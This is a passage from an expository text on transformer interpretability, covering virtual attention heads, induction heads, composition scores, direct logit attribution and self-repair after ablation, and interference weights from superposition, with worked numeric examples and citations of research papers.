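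| Token to head to head to output | 144 | How a token carried over two moves changes the prediction |

The direct path cannot move information between positions, so it can only learn pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama". A path through one head involves an earlier token, the current token and the next one. In a one-layer model, the tables for these paths let a reader predict particular mistakes. If a single head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The head's QK table links the earlier token only to the current one, and its OV table links it only to the next one, so neither can exclude a wrong combination of all three. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors by reading the weights, which is good evidence that direct reading works for short paths.

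"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" calls a pair of heads on the same path a virtual attention head, because it behaves like a single head with the attention pattern A^h2·A^h1 and the OV matrix W_OV^h2·W_OV^h1. For example, if each head puts 0.9 of its attention on the previous token and 0.1 on the current one, the virtual head puts 0.81 on the token two back, 0.18 on the previous token and 0.01 on the current one.

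### Why the attention patterns have to stay fixed

The formula treats the attention pattern A as given, but A depends on the text. Suppose a head divides its attention between two earlier tokens. Full attention to the first would raise an output score by 2, and attention to the second has no effect on it. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the head adds 1.8. If a different current token changes the query and reverses the shares, the head adds only 0.2. With the old pattern, the formula still gives 1.8, because neither earlier token has changed.

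Elhage and colleagues therefore imagine running the model twice, first to record the attention patterns and then with the recorded patterns in place of new ones. In the second run, the output is a linear function of the tokens, and the path sum reproduces it exactly. (One also has to fix the scaling factors of layer normalization, which they leave out of their equations.)

Fixing attention patterns is like fixing which ReLU units are active, except that almost any change in the input shifts the attention shares. A path sum with recorded patterns is therefore correct for the recorded text, but it generally gives the wrong slope because it leaves out the effect of those shifts.

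### What each path length contributes

The products of OV matrices suggested that no individual virtual head mattered much in the two-layer model. But 144 weak paths could still add up, so Elhage and colleagues measured the effect of each path length on the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. The procedure for two layers is:

1. Run the model normally and record all attention patterns.
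2. Run it with those patterns, but save each head's output instead of adding it to the stream. Only the direct path then reaches the output, and each saved output depends on the tokens alone.
3. Run it again with the same patterns, add the saved outputs to the stream in place of the new ones, and save the new ones. The result now includes all paths through at most one head.
4. Repeat the third step with the newly saved outputs. The result now includes paths through two heads, so it matches the complete model.

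The drop in loss from each run to the next is the marginal contribution of the path length that the next run adds. Paths through two heads had "a pretty small marginal effect". Among the paths through one head, those through the second layer mattered more. Elhage and colleagues concluded that an analysis of this model's output should focus on the direct path and the individual heads.

They expect virtual heads to matter more in larger models, which have far more of them. GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. It has 13¹² paths (about 23 trillion) if one counts chains of every length and ignores the MLP layers. Small contributions could add up to much more across that many paths than in a model with 169.

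The measurement is also limited because every run uses attention patterns from the complete model, including layer 2 patterns that depend on the heads in layer 1. It therefore attributes some effects that require two heads to paths through only one. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that the result rules out only one way for heads to combine, in which a later head copies information that an earlier head has already copied.

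### An induction head on a repeated phrase

An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. Take the text "green tea and green", after which the head should predict "tea". It needs the help of a head in layer 1 that always attends to the previous token. In this simplified version, the induction head's keys contain only what the previous-token head has written, a match gives an attention score of 5, and everything else gives 0:

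| Position | Token | Copied there by the previous-token head | Score for the query "green" | Attention from position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | green | nothing | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | tea | green | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | and | tea | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | green | and | 0 | 0.007 |

The previous-token head copies each token one position forward, so the stream at position 2 contains both "tea" and the information that "green" came before it. At position 4, the induction head forms a query from the current token, "green". This query matches the key at position 2 because that key comes from the copied "green", so the head attends to position 2. Its OV matrix then copies the token there, "tea", to the output.

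Without the previous-token head, all four scores would be 0, and each position would get an attention share of 0.25. Since "green" is at two of the positions, the same OV matrix would raise "green" twice as much as "tea". So we can tell from the induction head's own weights that it copies, but not that it continues sequences.

The path expansion of the output doesn't show the previous-token head's role either. The token "tea" reaches the output along a path that passes only through the induction head. If we remove the previous-token head but keep the recorded attention patterns, the induction head still attends to position 2 and predicts "tea". If we let the model recompute the patterns, it no longer predicts "tea". As with Pearl's direct effects, the result depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. Articles in the Transformer Circuits Thread describe a related gap in transcoder-based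 attribution graphs, which omit the computations that attention performs.

To find the missing influence, Elhage and colleagues also expanded the attention scores into paths. Each side of a score, query or key, can come straight from a token or through a head in layer 1. With 12 heads, that gives 13 × 13 = 169 terms for every head in layer 2. In the induction head, the important term takes the query directly from the current token and the key through the previous-token head:

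W_Eᵀ · W_QK^h2 · W_OV^h1 · W_E

This is again a table of tokens against tokens, which should have high values where the two tokens are the same. The mechanism is therefore visible in the weights, but only in a product that includes the earlier head.

To test the explanation, Elhage and colleagues gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one in an earlier repetition. Because the tokens were random, ordinary statistics about which words follow each other could not have helped. Elhage and colleagues also computed the eigenvalues of the tables. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own score, as copying and matching both require. All induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both their OV table and the matching table above. The heads had first attracted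 attention because the product that gives the matching table was large, but a large product can have eigenvalues of either sign, so the test wasn't circular. It isn't conclusive, though, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the scores of some individual tokens.

Gradients can miss the previous-token head as well. Elhage and colleagues point out that when an induction head attends very confidently, small changes in its keys have almost no effect. In the example, the slope of the attention share with respect to its score is 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02. Extending this slope over the whole score of 5 would predict a drop of about 0.1 if the match disappeared, but the share actually falls from 0.98 to 0.25.

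### Composition scores

An earlier head can affect a later head's queries, keys or values, and Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. Induction heads use K-composition, and virtual heads come from V-composition. To find out which heads combine without running the model, they computed a composition score for each pair. For K-composition it is

‖W_QK^h2·W_OV^h1‖ / (‖W_QK^h2‖·‖W_OV^h1‖),

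where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Q-composition uses the transpose of W_QK^h2, and V-composition uses W_OV^h2 instead. Since the norm squares every entry, the score has no sign. Like Garson's formula, it can show that a route is strong but not what the route does.

If each head used only one direction of the stream, the score would be the absolute cosine of the angle between the direction the earlier head writes to and the direction the later head reads from, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Real heads use many directions, so even heads that use the same ones can score well below 1. Two heads that use the same 64 directions equally score only 8/(8 × 8) = 0.125. Two heads with random orientations in a stream of 768 dimensions score about 1/√768 = 0.036, so a raw score of 0.036 is no evidence of a connection. Elhage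 and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average score of random matrices with the same shapes.

Their first diagram of these scores showed significant composition with only one head in layer 1, the previous-token head. They later found a bug in their software, which had rearranged the matrices in the product to save time. Rearranging them preserves the eigenvalues but not the Frobenius norm. The corrected diagram keeps the link from the previous-token head to the induction heads but shows more composition elsewhere. For example, two induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The mistaken formula measured whether an induction head's query uses the same directions that the previous-token head writes to. This is specific to induction, so the first diagram was cleaner than the corrected one, which uses the general score.

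### Do the scores find the heads that interact?

In larger models, researchers have mostly tested composition scores on a circuit in GPT-2 small whose heads earlier experiments had identified. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Ann and Ben went to the shop, Ann gave a bag to" with "Ben". Duplicate-token heads detect the repeated name, inhibition heads reduce later heads' attention to it, and mover heads copy the other name to the output.

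Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found that heads known to interact in this circuit did not reliably have higher composition scores than random heads. They split each head's matrix into 64 parts with one direction each and scored the parts separately. This worked much better, because a strong link through one direction can disappear in a score that covers all 64. For the link between an inhibition head in layer 8 and a mover head in layer 9, one part of the inhibition head scored five standard deviations above that head's average part. Removing the highest-scoring part generally weakened the inhibition by 7–14%, although it had little effect for one of the four inhibition heads.

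In GPT-2 small, the split revealed links through queries and values, but not the link through keys between a previous-token head and an induction head. Composition through keys was the clearest kind in the two-layer model.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compared composition scores with a measure that ignores the size of the weights. The Projection Kernel adds up the squared cosines of the angles between the directions that one head writes to and those that another reads from, so every direction counts equally. For heads with 64 dimensions, it ranges from 0 to 64, and random heads in GPT-2 small would average about 5.3. Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked pairs of heads by each measure and checked how well the top pairs picked out heads with known roles in the name task. The table gives the area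 under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect:

| Model | Composition score | Projection Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.265 | 0.395 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.141 | 0.268 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | 0.190 | 0.251 |

In GPT-2 small, 36 of the 144 heads had a known role, so a random ranking would get about 0.25. On average, the composition score was hardly better than chance. It did best for links through keys, at 0.352, compared with 0.227 for queries and 0.215 for values.

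Part of the Projection Kernel's advantage comes from using fewer matrices. A link through queries involves what one head writes and what the other's query matrix reads, but the composition score also includes the first head's value matrix and the second head's key matrix. Leaving those two out raised the average from 0.265 to 0.303. Most of the remaining gain probably comes from ignoring the size of the weights, since size lets a few strong directions dominate the composition score. For links through values, however, the Projection Kernel scored only 0.289, while a measure based on how well one matrix can be rotated onto another scored 0.428.

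The test is also indirect, because it counts a head as correct if it has a known role, even if the pair that put it on the list doesn't interact. A high-scoring pair may also do something useful in a task that nobody has studied. Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that some links found in experiments on the name task also have low Projection Kernel values. The results are stronger evidence against using composition scores as a guide to this circuit than for using the Projection Kernel.

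Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, applied composition norms to a much larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads. They added up the norms for queries, keys and values without dividing by the size of the individual matrices, and compared the result with correlations in the heads' activity on ordinary text. Groups of four heads in this model share their key and value matrices, so heads in the same group had nearly identical incoming key and value links. Their activity was also about twice as strongly correlated as that of heads from different groups in the same layer (0.360 against 0.176). This shows that shared weights lead to similar activity, but not that a high composition norm between two heads means that one affects the other.

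The Q and K scores have a further problem in Llama-3.1. The model encodes position by rotating each query and key according to its token's position, so the matrix between two tokens changes with the distance between them. Merullo and colleagues note that these scores can't be computed cleanly for such models. Li and colleagues' formula contains no rotation, so it describes a head attending to its own position, but an induction head has to attend to earlier positions.

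More direct tests require running the model. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) ablates the query, key and value pathways separately in a two-layer model to find which ones it relies on for the name task. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) looks for a small set of earlier heads in GPT-2 whose outputs can explain a later head's attention. These sets generally included heads already known to work with the later one, and interventions showed that most of the links between heads affected GPT-2's performance on the name task.

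## Direct contributions to a language model's output, and later layers that offset them

Composition scores estimate how strongly one head acts on another, but researchers more often want to know how strongly a component acts on the model's output. The usual method measures only the direct path. It multiplies what the component writes by the output matrix W_U and leaves out any effect through later layers. The result can be large even when removing the component would barely change the output, because later layers often offset part of what earlier ones write.

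### Reading a component through the output matrix

The next-token scores that W_U produces are called logits. Before W_U reads the residual stream, layer normalization divides it by a factor S, which grows with the length of the vector. Because the stream is a plain sum, the logit of token t splits into one term per component if we hold S at its value from the normal run:

logit_t = Σ_c (w_t · c) / S

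Here c is the vector a component writes and w_t is the row of W_U for token t. Direct logit attribution credits each component with its own term. For example, if a head writes (3, 1), w_t is (1, −1) and S is 1, the head contributes 3 − 1 = +2 to the logit for t.

The logit lens applies the same matrix to the whole stream partway through the model. *LLM Microscope* (2025) gives the formula z = W_U·h, where h is the stream after some layer, so z shows roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there. In early layers the result is often gibberish. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the stream there may hold information, such as a token's position, in directions that don't affect z.

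The tuned lens adds a translator for each layer, consisting of a matrix and a constant trained to bring the lens's predictions as close as possible to the model's final ones. This training can build the usual effect of later layers into the translator. If later layers regularly remove 95% of some signal, a good translator will shrink it too, so the tuned lens no longer gives a purely direct reading. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses a tuned lens to correct the direct scores of early heads. However, an exploratory check on 100 prompts in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found little difference between the two lenses.

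Direct contributions add up in logits but not in probabilities, as *IG-Lens* (2026) points out. Suppose a model has only two possible next tokens, with equal logits, and two components each raise the first token's logit by 2. The first component to act raises that token's probability from 50% to 88%, and the second raises it from 88% to 98%.

### A direct effect of +2 and a total effect near zero

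Suppose a component P contributes +2 to the logit of the correct token. A later component N reads P's output and contributes b − 0.95·P, where b is a constant. The table shows what happens for two values of b:

| | P | N | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure (b = 0), normal run | +2 | −1.9 | 0.1 |
| Erasure, P ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup (b = 1.9), normal run | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| Backup, P ablated | 0 | +1.9 | 1.9 |

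In both cases P has a direct effect of +2, an indirect effect of −1.9 and a total effect of +0.1. With erasure, a careful reader of the direct contributions could notice that N's contribution opposes P's. With backup, N contributes nothing in the normal run, so the direct contributions don't show that the model can produce nearly the same output without P.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses similar toy models to explain why direct contributions and ablations can disagree. In its version of backup, N switches on only when something has changed P. In the models here, N always responds to P in the same way, and backup and erasure differ only in the constant.

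### Compensation after an ablation

McGrath and colleagues tested Chinchilla 7B, a language model with 32 layers, on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner plays. For each attention and MLP layer, they computed the direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer. They then ablated the layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, and measured how far the logit fell. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the direct contribution, even though ablation also deprives later layers of information and so should lower the logit by at least that much.

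Two changes in later layers partly offset the loss. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more, which is called the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. At middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a contribution of +2 would lower the logit by only about 0.6. Compensation was most closely related to direct contribution at layer 23, where the relation explained 92% of the variance. By that depth, almost all of the compensation came from MLPs.

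By contrast, ablating early layers had large effects on the output, although they contributed almost nothing to it directly. Ranking layers by direct contribution would therefore have missed them.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many later heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models showed self-repair on the tokens where they contributed most. But the amount varied greatly from token to token, and removing a head sometimes raised the logit. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single simple mechanism was unlikely to explain self-repair.

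They traced part of the repair to a few neurons in the last MLP layer. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Such neurons often opposed the head in the normal run and opposed it less after the ablation, as N does in the erasure example. Which neurons compensated also differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

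Both erasure and backup occur in the circuit of GPT-2 small that completes sentences with the right name. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) ablated the three main mover heads, which copy the name to the output. Two later heads that normally lower the name's logit then lowered it less, which accounted for 39% of the self-repair by later heads. Backup heads, which had done little in the normal run, began to copy the name.

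The reason for this compensation is still uncertain. The researchers who first described backup heads suspected dropout, a training method that randomly switches units off, but Chinchilla 7B also compensates, and DeepMind trained it without dropout. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many components refine a running guess, so a later one can do what an earlier one left undone. They note that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have this kind of backup, which counts against the idea as a general explanation.

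### Normalisation: repair or measurement error?

Even a head with no layers after it can appear to have a backup. Removing its output usually shortens the stream, so S falls and the remaining contributions to the logit are scaled up. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 12, of which the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head scales up the rest by 2%. The new logit is 11.5 × 1.02 = 11.73. It has fallen by 0.27 instead of 0.5, although no other component's output has changed.

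Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They call the figure rough because self-repair is hard to express as a percentage when direct effects are small. Replacing a head's output with zero can change S especially strongly.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, treat the same rescaling as an error in direct logit attribution. They define a head's direct effect as the change in the logits when they subtract its output from the final stream and recompute S. For heads in GPT-2 small, attribution differed from this effect by 49% of the effect's average size. They then fine-tuned the model to work with S replaced by a fixed number, and the error fell to exactly zero. In the example above, attribution gives 0.5 and their direct effect is 0.27. Both values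 are correct, but they measure different quantities, because attribution holds S fixed and the direct effect lets it change.

Measuring the margin, the gap between the correct token's logit and the runner-up's, avoids most of the problem. Oskin (2026) recommends this in *Through the Looking Glass*, after finding that changes in raw logits gave impossible results on GPT-2. If the runner-up has a logit of 10 and the head doesn't contribute to it, ablating the head raises that logit to 10.2. The margin falls from 2 to 1.53, a drop of 0.47, which is close to the head's contribution of 0.5.

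### Do later units react to damage?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the units that compensate for an ablated component do nothing new after the ablation. On this account, they always oppose the component with a fixed strength, and the ablation only removes what they were opposing. This differs from what words such as "repair" and "backup" suggest, which is that the model detects a missing component and replaces it.

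They had four models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers moved the activations of these core neurons in steps from the normal value to the value for the opposite statement, rather than deleting the neurons. A unit that switches on when a signal disappears should stay flat and then rise, while one with a fixed response should follow a straight line, like N in the example.

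Most units' responses followed a straight line. Of the 81 later units that the core could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 opposed the core. Lines fitted to the responses at three settings also predicted the responses at two intermediate settings, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. In the name task in GPT-2 small, the responses of seven of the ten heads tested followed a line, and all seven heads opposed the mover heads' signal.

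This is good evidence that these units don't work like switches, but it covers only two narrow tasks. The researchers selected the 81 units because their output weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsity, so other units may behave differently. The responses also flattened out once the core's signal went well past the opposite value.

The weights partly predicted the compensation. The more closely a unit's reading weights aligned with the direction in which the core writes, the steeper its slope tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. But this measure of alignment has no sign, so it can't distinguish a unit that opposes the core's signal from one that passes it on.

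The study also explains why different kinds of ablation can give different results. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 5 for a true statement and 3 for the false version, with a neutral value of 4. The false statement puts the neuron 1 below neutral, but setting it to zero puts it 4 below, which pushes the verdict towards false four times as hard. The experimenter meant to remove the signal, but the later units respond to a large signal towards false.

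Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than the 30% Rushing and Nanda found. The two figures are compatible because swapping an activation for its value on a similar sentence does not necessarily shorten the residual stream much, and a difference between logits is less sensitive to rescaling than a single logit.

### Erasure in a normal run

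In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found that some attention heads in GELU-4L, a four-layer model, erase another head's output without any ablation. They tracked the output of head 2 in layer 0 through the residual stream. Almost all of it remained at the end of layer 1, but only 12% was left after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of those eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together cancelled about 91% of the output. When the researchers removed the early head's output from the value inputs of these six heads, most of the erasure disappeared.

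Direct logit attribution doesn't account for the erasing heads, so it can overstate the early head's effect on the output. One test prompt was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completed with "bottom". Attribution scored the early head as favouring "bottom" over "top". When Janiak and colleagues fed that head unrelated text, its score hardly changed. The same happened on three other prompts, while other heads with high scores lost them in this test.

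The head can't have been using the sentence about the cupboard. The researchers go further and conclude that the head doesn't contribute to these predictions at all, but a head that always favours "bottom" would give the same result. The erasure is better evidence that the original head's net contribution is small. In a separate sample of text, the erasing heads removed an average of about 61% of the original head's apparent effect on the gap between the top two tokens.

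The study concerns one head in GELU-4L, a tiny model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in much larger models. They compared what adjacent layers add to the stream on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's contribution tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. That is large for a stream of 4,096 dimensions, where the similarity of two random vectors would almost always lie within 0.05 of zero.

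Such a similarity could arise without one layer responding to the other. To test this, Patrawala and colleagues strengthened or weakened a layer's output before the next layer received it, and the opposition grew or shrank almost in proportion. They also used the next layer's Jacobian to examine the directions in which the earlier layer had written most strongly. The next layer cancelled some of these directions almost completely and reinforced others by about half.

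The correction was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, but it was absent in GPT-2 and Phi. Much of the early work on direct logit attribution used GPT-2, so the method may work less well on the middle layers of newer models than its success in GPT-2 suggests.

### The first MLP as part of the embedding

Ignoring an intermediate layer can also give misleading results at the model's input. One can see how a head treats each token by multiplying the head's matrices by the embedding W_E, as Elhage and colleagues did in their attention-only models. But GPT-2 small has an MLP in its first layer, and later heads get their information about the token mostly from this MLP's output.

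McDougall and colleagues subtracted the raw embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP. On 3,000 documents, the model's average loss went from 3.047 to 3.044, so it predicted slightly better without the raw embedding. They therefore replace W_E with an effective embedding, which is the first MLP's output for each token with attention removed. The MLP is nonlinear, but without attention its output depends on a single token, so one can compute it once for every token in the vocabulary and use the results as a fixed table.

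They used this table to study head 7 in layer 10, one of the two heads that lower the correct name's logit in the name task. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. This suppression should appear in the head's OV table when the effective embedding replaces W_E. The table is then W_U·W_OV·MLP₀(W_E), where MLP₀ is the first MLP. For 85% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten that the head would suppress most. On real text, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed in 78% of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token.

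The attention head's query depends on what the model is about to predict, so McDougall and colleagues used W_U for the query and the effective embedding for the keys. In 96% of the rows, the highest score was for the same token as both query and key. The match was much weaker when they used the effective embedding for both, so the head compares predictions with earlier tokens rather than tokens with each other.

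The effective embedding is an approximation. When the researchers reduced the head's keys to this one component, its attention to important tokens fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. When they instead passed each token through all the layers before the head without context, the drop was only 0.06. The layers between the effective embedding and the head therefore also add something to the token's representation, and context accounts for some of the remaining drop.

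### What direct readings get right

Direct logit attribution needs one run of the model and a matrix multiplication. Oskin's main test model has the architecture of GPT-2 small, with 46,080 MLP neurons and attention channels in total, so ablating each one separately would take 46,080 further runs for a single prediction. Direct logit attribution also gives the exact amount each component adds to a logit when S is held fixed.

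Ranking components by their direct contributions also helps identify which ones affect the prediction. In Oskin's model, removing the components with the largest direct contributions usually changed the prediction, and the median number needed was 13. Removing the same number at random changed it in at most 5% of cases. The contributions predicted the size of the effect less reliably, since the logit fell by only 42% to 50% of the sum of the removed contributions.

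Contributions have to be added with their signs, as in the connection-weight formula for small networks. Across 18 models, contributions against the predicted token were a median of seven times as large as the net contribution. In Oskin's main model, 53 components accounted for 90% of the net contribution, but it took 23,971 components to reach 90% of the total when signs were ignored. The 53 components are a better guide to what drives the prediction, but because the net is a small difference between large opposing sums, later layers could easily change the result.

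Direct readings tend to be better near the output because fewer layers remain to alter what a component writes. Oskin found that a signal written before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the final layer, compared with up to eight tenths for one written in the last third of the layers. For example, the head that suppresses repeated words in GPT-2 small is in the second-to-last layer, and most of its effect on the loss is direct.

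Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found similar evidence in Llama 3.1 70B in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* Skipping a layer in the second half changed later layers' outputs relatively little, although it still affected the prediction. Logit lens predictions also began to approach the final prediction around the middle of the model. But a small change to a layer's overall output can offset a contribution to one logit. In Chinchilla 7B, compensation was strongest about 70% of the way through the model, so a direct reading isn't necessarily reliable just because the layer is in the second half.

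Even a correct list of the largest direct contributors leaves out the components they depend on. Oskin kept a few components active at the position of the prediction and set all others there to zero. Keeping only the eight largest direct contributors reproduced the model's prediction in only 7% of cases. A search that could also add the components feeding them found sets that reproduced it, with a median size of eight components.

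## A one-layer transformer with misleading large weights

Later layers can offset a component's direct contribution, but direct weights can mislead even in a one-layer model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) reports every virtual weight of such a model was calculated, and that some of the largest do nothing useful. The researchers attribute these weights to superposition, whose effect on weights is easier to see in a toy model.

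### Why overlapping features create unwanted weights

When two layers store their features in superposition, the weights between them overlap as well. Chris Olah named this effect "weight superposition" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. Suppose feature A overlaps with feature B in one layer, and feature C overlaps with feature D in the next, each pair with an inner product of 0.5. If training creates a connection of strength 8 from A to C, it also creates one of strength 8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2 from B to D, even if B and D are unrelated.

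Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied this in a network that squeezes 100 features into 20 dimensions and then tries to recover them:

x′ = ReLU(U·x + b), with U = WᵀW

Here x holds the values of the features, and W is a matrix with 20 rows and 100 columns. Each feature is active in 2% of the examples, and the network must return every value unchanged. It therefore needs only the 100 diagonal entries of U, which connect each feature to itself. The other 9,900 entries connect unrelated features.

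Those entries can't all be zero. U passes through 20 dimensions, so its rank is at most 20, but a diagonal matrix with 100 nonzero entries has rank 100. If every feature's direction has length 1, the squared entries of U add up to at least 100²/20 = 500. The diagonal contributes only 100, so the unwanted weights have a root-mean-square of at least 0.2.

The network can still perform well because the ReLU removes many of the errors. In the earlier example of three features 120 degrees apart, every unwanted weight is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the three outputs receive 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns the negative values into zero. If the first two features are both active with a value of 1, the outputs receive 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the first two are half as large as they should be. At a density of 2%, a given pair of independent features is active together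 in only one example in 2,500.

The interference from an overlap thus depends on how often the features are active together. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) measures it by multiplying the overlap by the share of examples in which both features are active and by the average product of their values in those examples. Two features with an overlap of 0.9 that are never active together have an interference of zero, while two with an overlap of 0.1 that are active together in half of the examples, with an average product of 4, have an interference of 0.2.

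This explains why unwanted weights can be large. In another toy model, Olah and colleagues used two sets of features that never occur together, and some weights between the sets were very large and negative. These weights are probably harmless, because when the source feature is active, the target feature should be zero anyway, and the ReLU returns zero for any negative input.

### Two definitions of interference

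Olah and colleagues define interference weights in two ways. The first defines interference as the difference between the observed weights and ideal weights, which are roughly those the network would learn if it had a separate adjustable weight for every pair of features. The second tests each weight by ablation. If removing the weight raises the loss, it is real, and if the loss falls or stays the same, it is interference.

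The definitions can give different results for the same weight. Superposition often makes useful weights smaller than the ideal ones. If a weight is 0.8 and the ideal is 1, the difference of −0.2 is interference under the comparison, but the whole weight is real under the ablation test. Turner and colleagues use the ablation test.

Retraining the network from different random starting weights also helps to tell real weights from interference weights. In the toy model, the real weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the size of an interference weight in one network did not predict its size in the other.

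In this toy model the real weights are also mostly larger, so a reader could ignore the small ones. Olah and colleagues therefore built a harder version with 128 features in 16 dimensions, trained to compute y = ReLU(A·x + v), where A connects only about 200 of the 16,384 possible pairs, with random strengths between 0 and 1. In the trained network, many interference weights were as large as real ones, so no threshold on size could separate them. The researchers tried substitutes for the ablation test that need less computation, such as how often both features are active or how much the source contributes on average while the target is active. They describe all of these results as very preliminary.

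Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) repeated the harder experiment in *Matryoshka Attribution* and objected that testing weights one at a time ignores their joint effects. For example, suppose two inputs always have the same value and their weights to an output are +0.5 and −0.5, so their contributions cancel. Other inputs already set the output to the correct positive value. Removing either weight alone causes an error, so both look useful, but removing both changes nothing.

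Arora and colleagues instead used gradient descent to rank the weights by which to keep first, testing many weights at once. Keeping only the top-ranked weights gave a lower loss than keeping all of them, and the learned ranking did much better than the substitutes that need less compute. So interference weights can do measurable harm together. However, Arora and colleagues had to leave the compressing matrix untrained to reproduce the pattern, which may make the interference worse than in a network where that matrix is trained.

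Whether to discard interference weights depends on the purpose of the analysis. They really connect features, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that lead a network to a wrong answer. Olah and colleagues think alignment research can probably ignore them, but are not fully convinced.

### A language model as 331 million weights

Turner and colleagues trained a transformer with about 2.9 million parameters on English text and code. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, a residual stream of 256 dimensions, four attention heads and an MLP with 1,024 neurons. It has no layer normalization, so its virtual weights are exact. The researchers replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and added the transcoder's error back as a separate correction, so the rewritten model gives the same output as the original.

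The nodes of the rewritten model are tokens, positions, features and logits. With 1,024 possible positions, there are 5,120 inputs. Multiplying out the matrices between the nodes gives six families of weights:

| Family | What each weight connects | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens → logits | An input and a next-token score | 21.0 million |
| Tokens → features | An input and a transcoder feature | 21.0 million |
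| Features → logits | A feature and a next-token score | 16.8 million |
| Tokens → OV → logits | An input that a head attends to and a next-token score | 83.9 million |
| Tokens → OV → features | An input that a head attends to and a feature | 83.9 million |
| QK | An input that a head attends from and one it attends to | 104.9 million |

"Tokens" includes positions here, and the last three families have a separate set of weights for each head. There are about 331 million weights in total, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model. The 21 million weights from tokens to logits come from only about two million trained numbers and a fixed table of positions, so training couldn't set each one independently.

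### Completing ACETYLCHOLINE

The training text includes academic titles in capital letters, and the model can complete the name of the neurotransmitter ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after the token "IN". But the largest weight from "IN" is to the logit for "utions", a token that never follows it in the training text.

If this pair had its own trainable weight, training could only have lowered it. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's logit is the token's probability, minus 1 if that token is the correct one. For a token that never comes next, the slope is never negative, so gradient descent would not raise the weight. Turner and colleagues infer that the weight is large because it shares the residual stream with other connections. Tokens and logits are known in advance, so this example can't be a transcoder error.

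The logits are the sum of three paths: the direct path from the current token and position, the path through attention and the path through the MLP. None of them gives "E" its highest score. The direct path most favours " Mrs", because it also includes the weights from the current position. The attention path most favours "ely", and the MLP path most favours "ATION". "E" comes out on top because it is the one token that scores fairly high on all three. Made-up numbers show how this works:

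| Token | Direct path | Attention path | MLP path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| ATION | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| ely | 0 | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Mrs | 5 | −2 | −1 | 2 |

A reader who looked only at the top token of each path would get three wrong answers.

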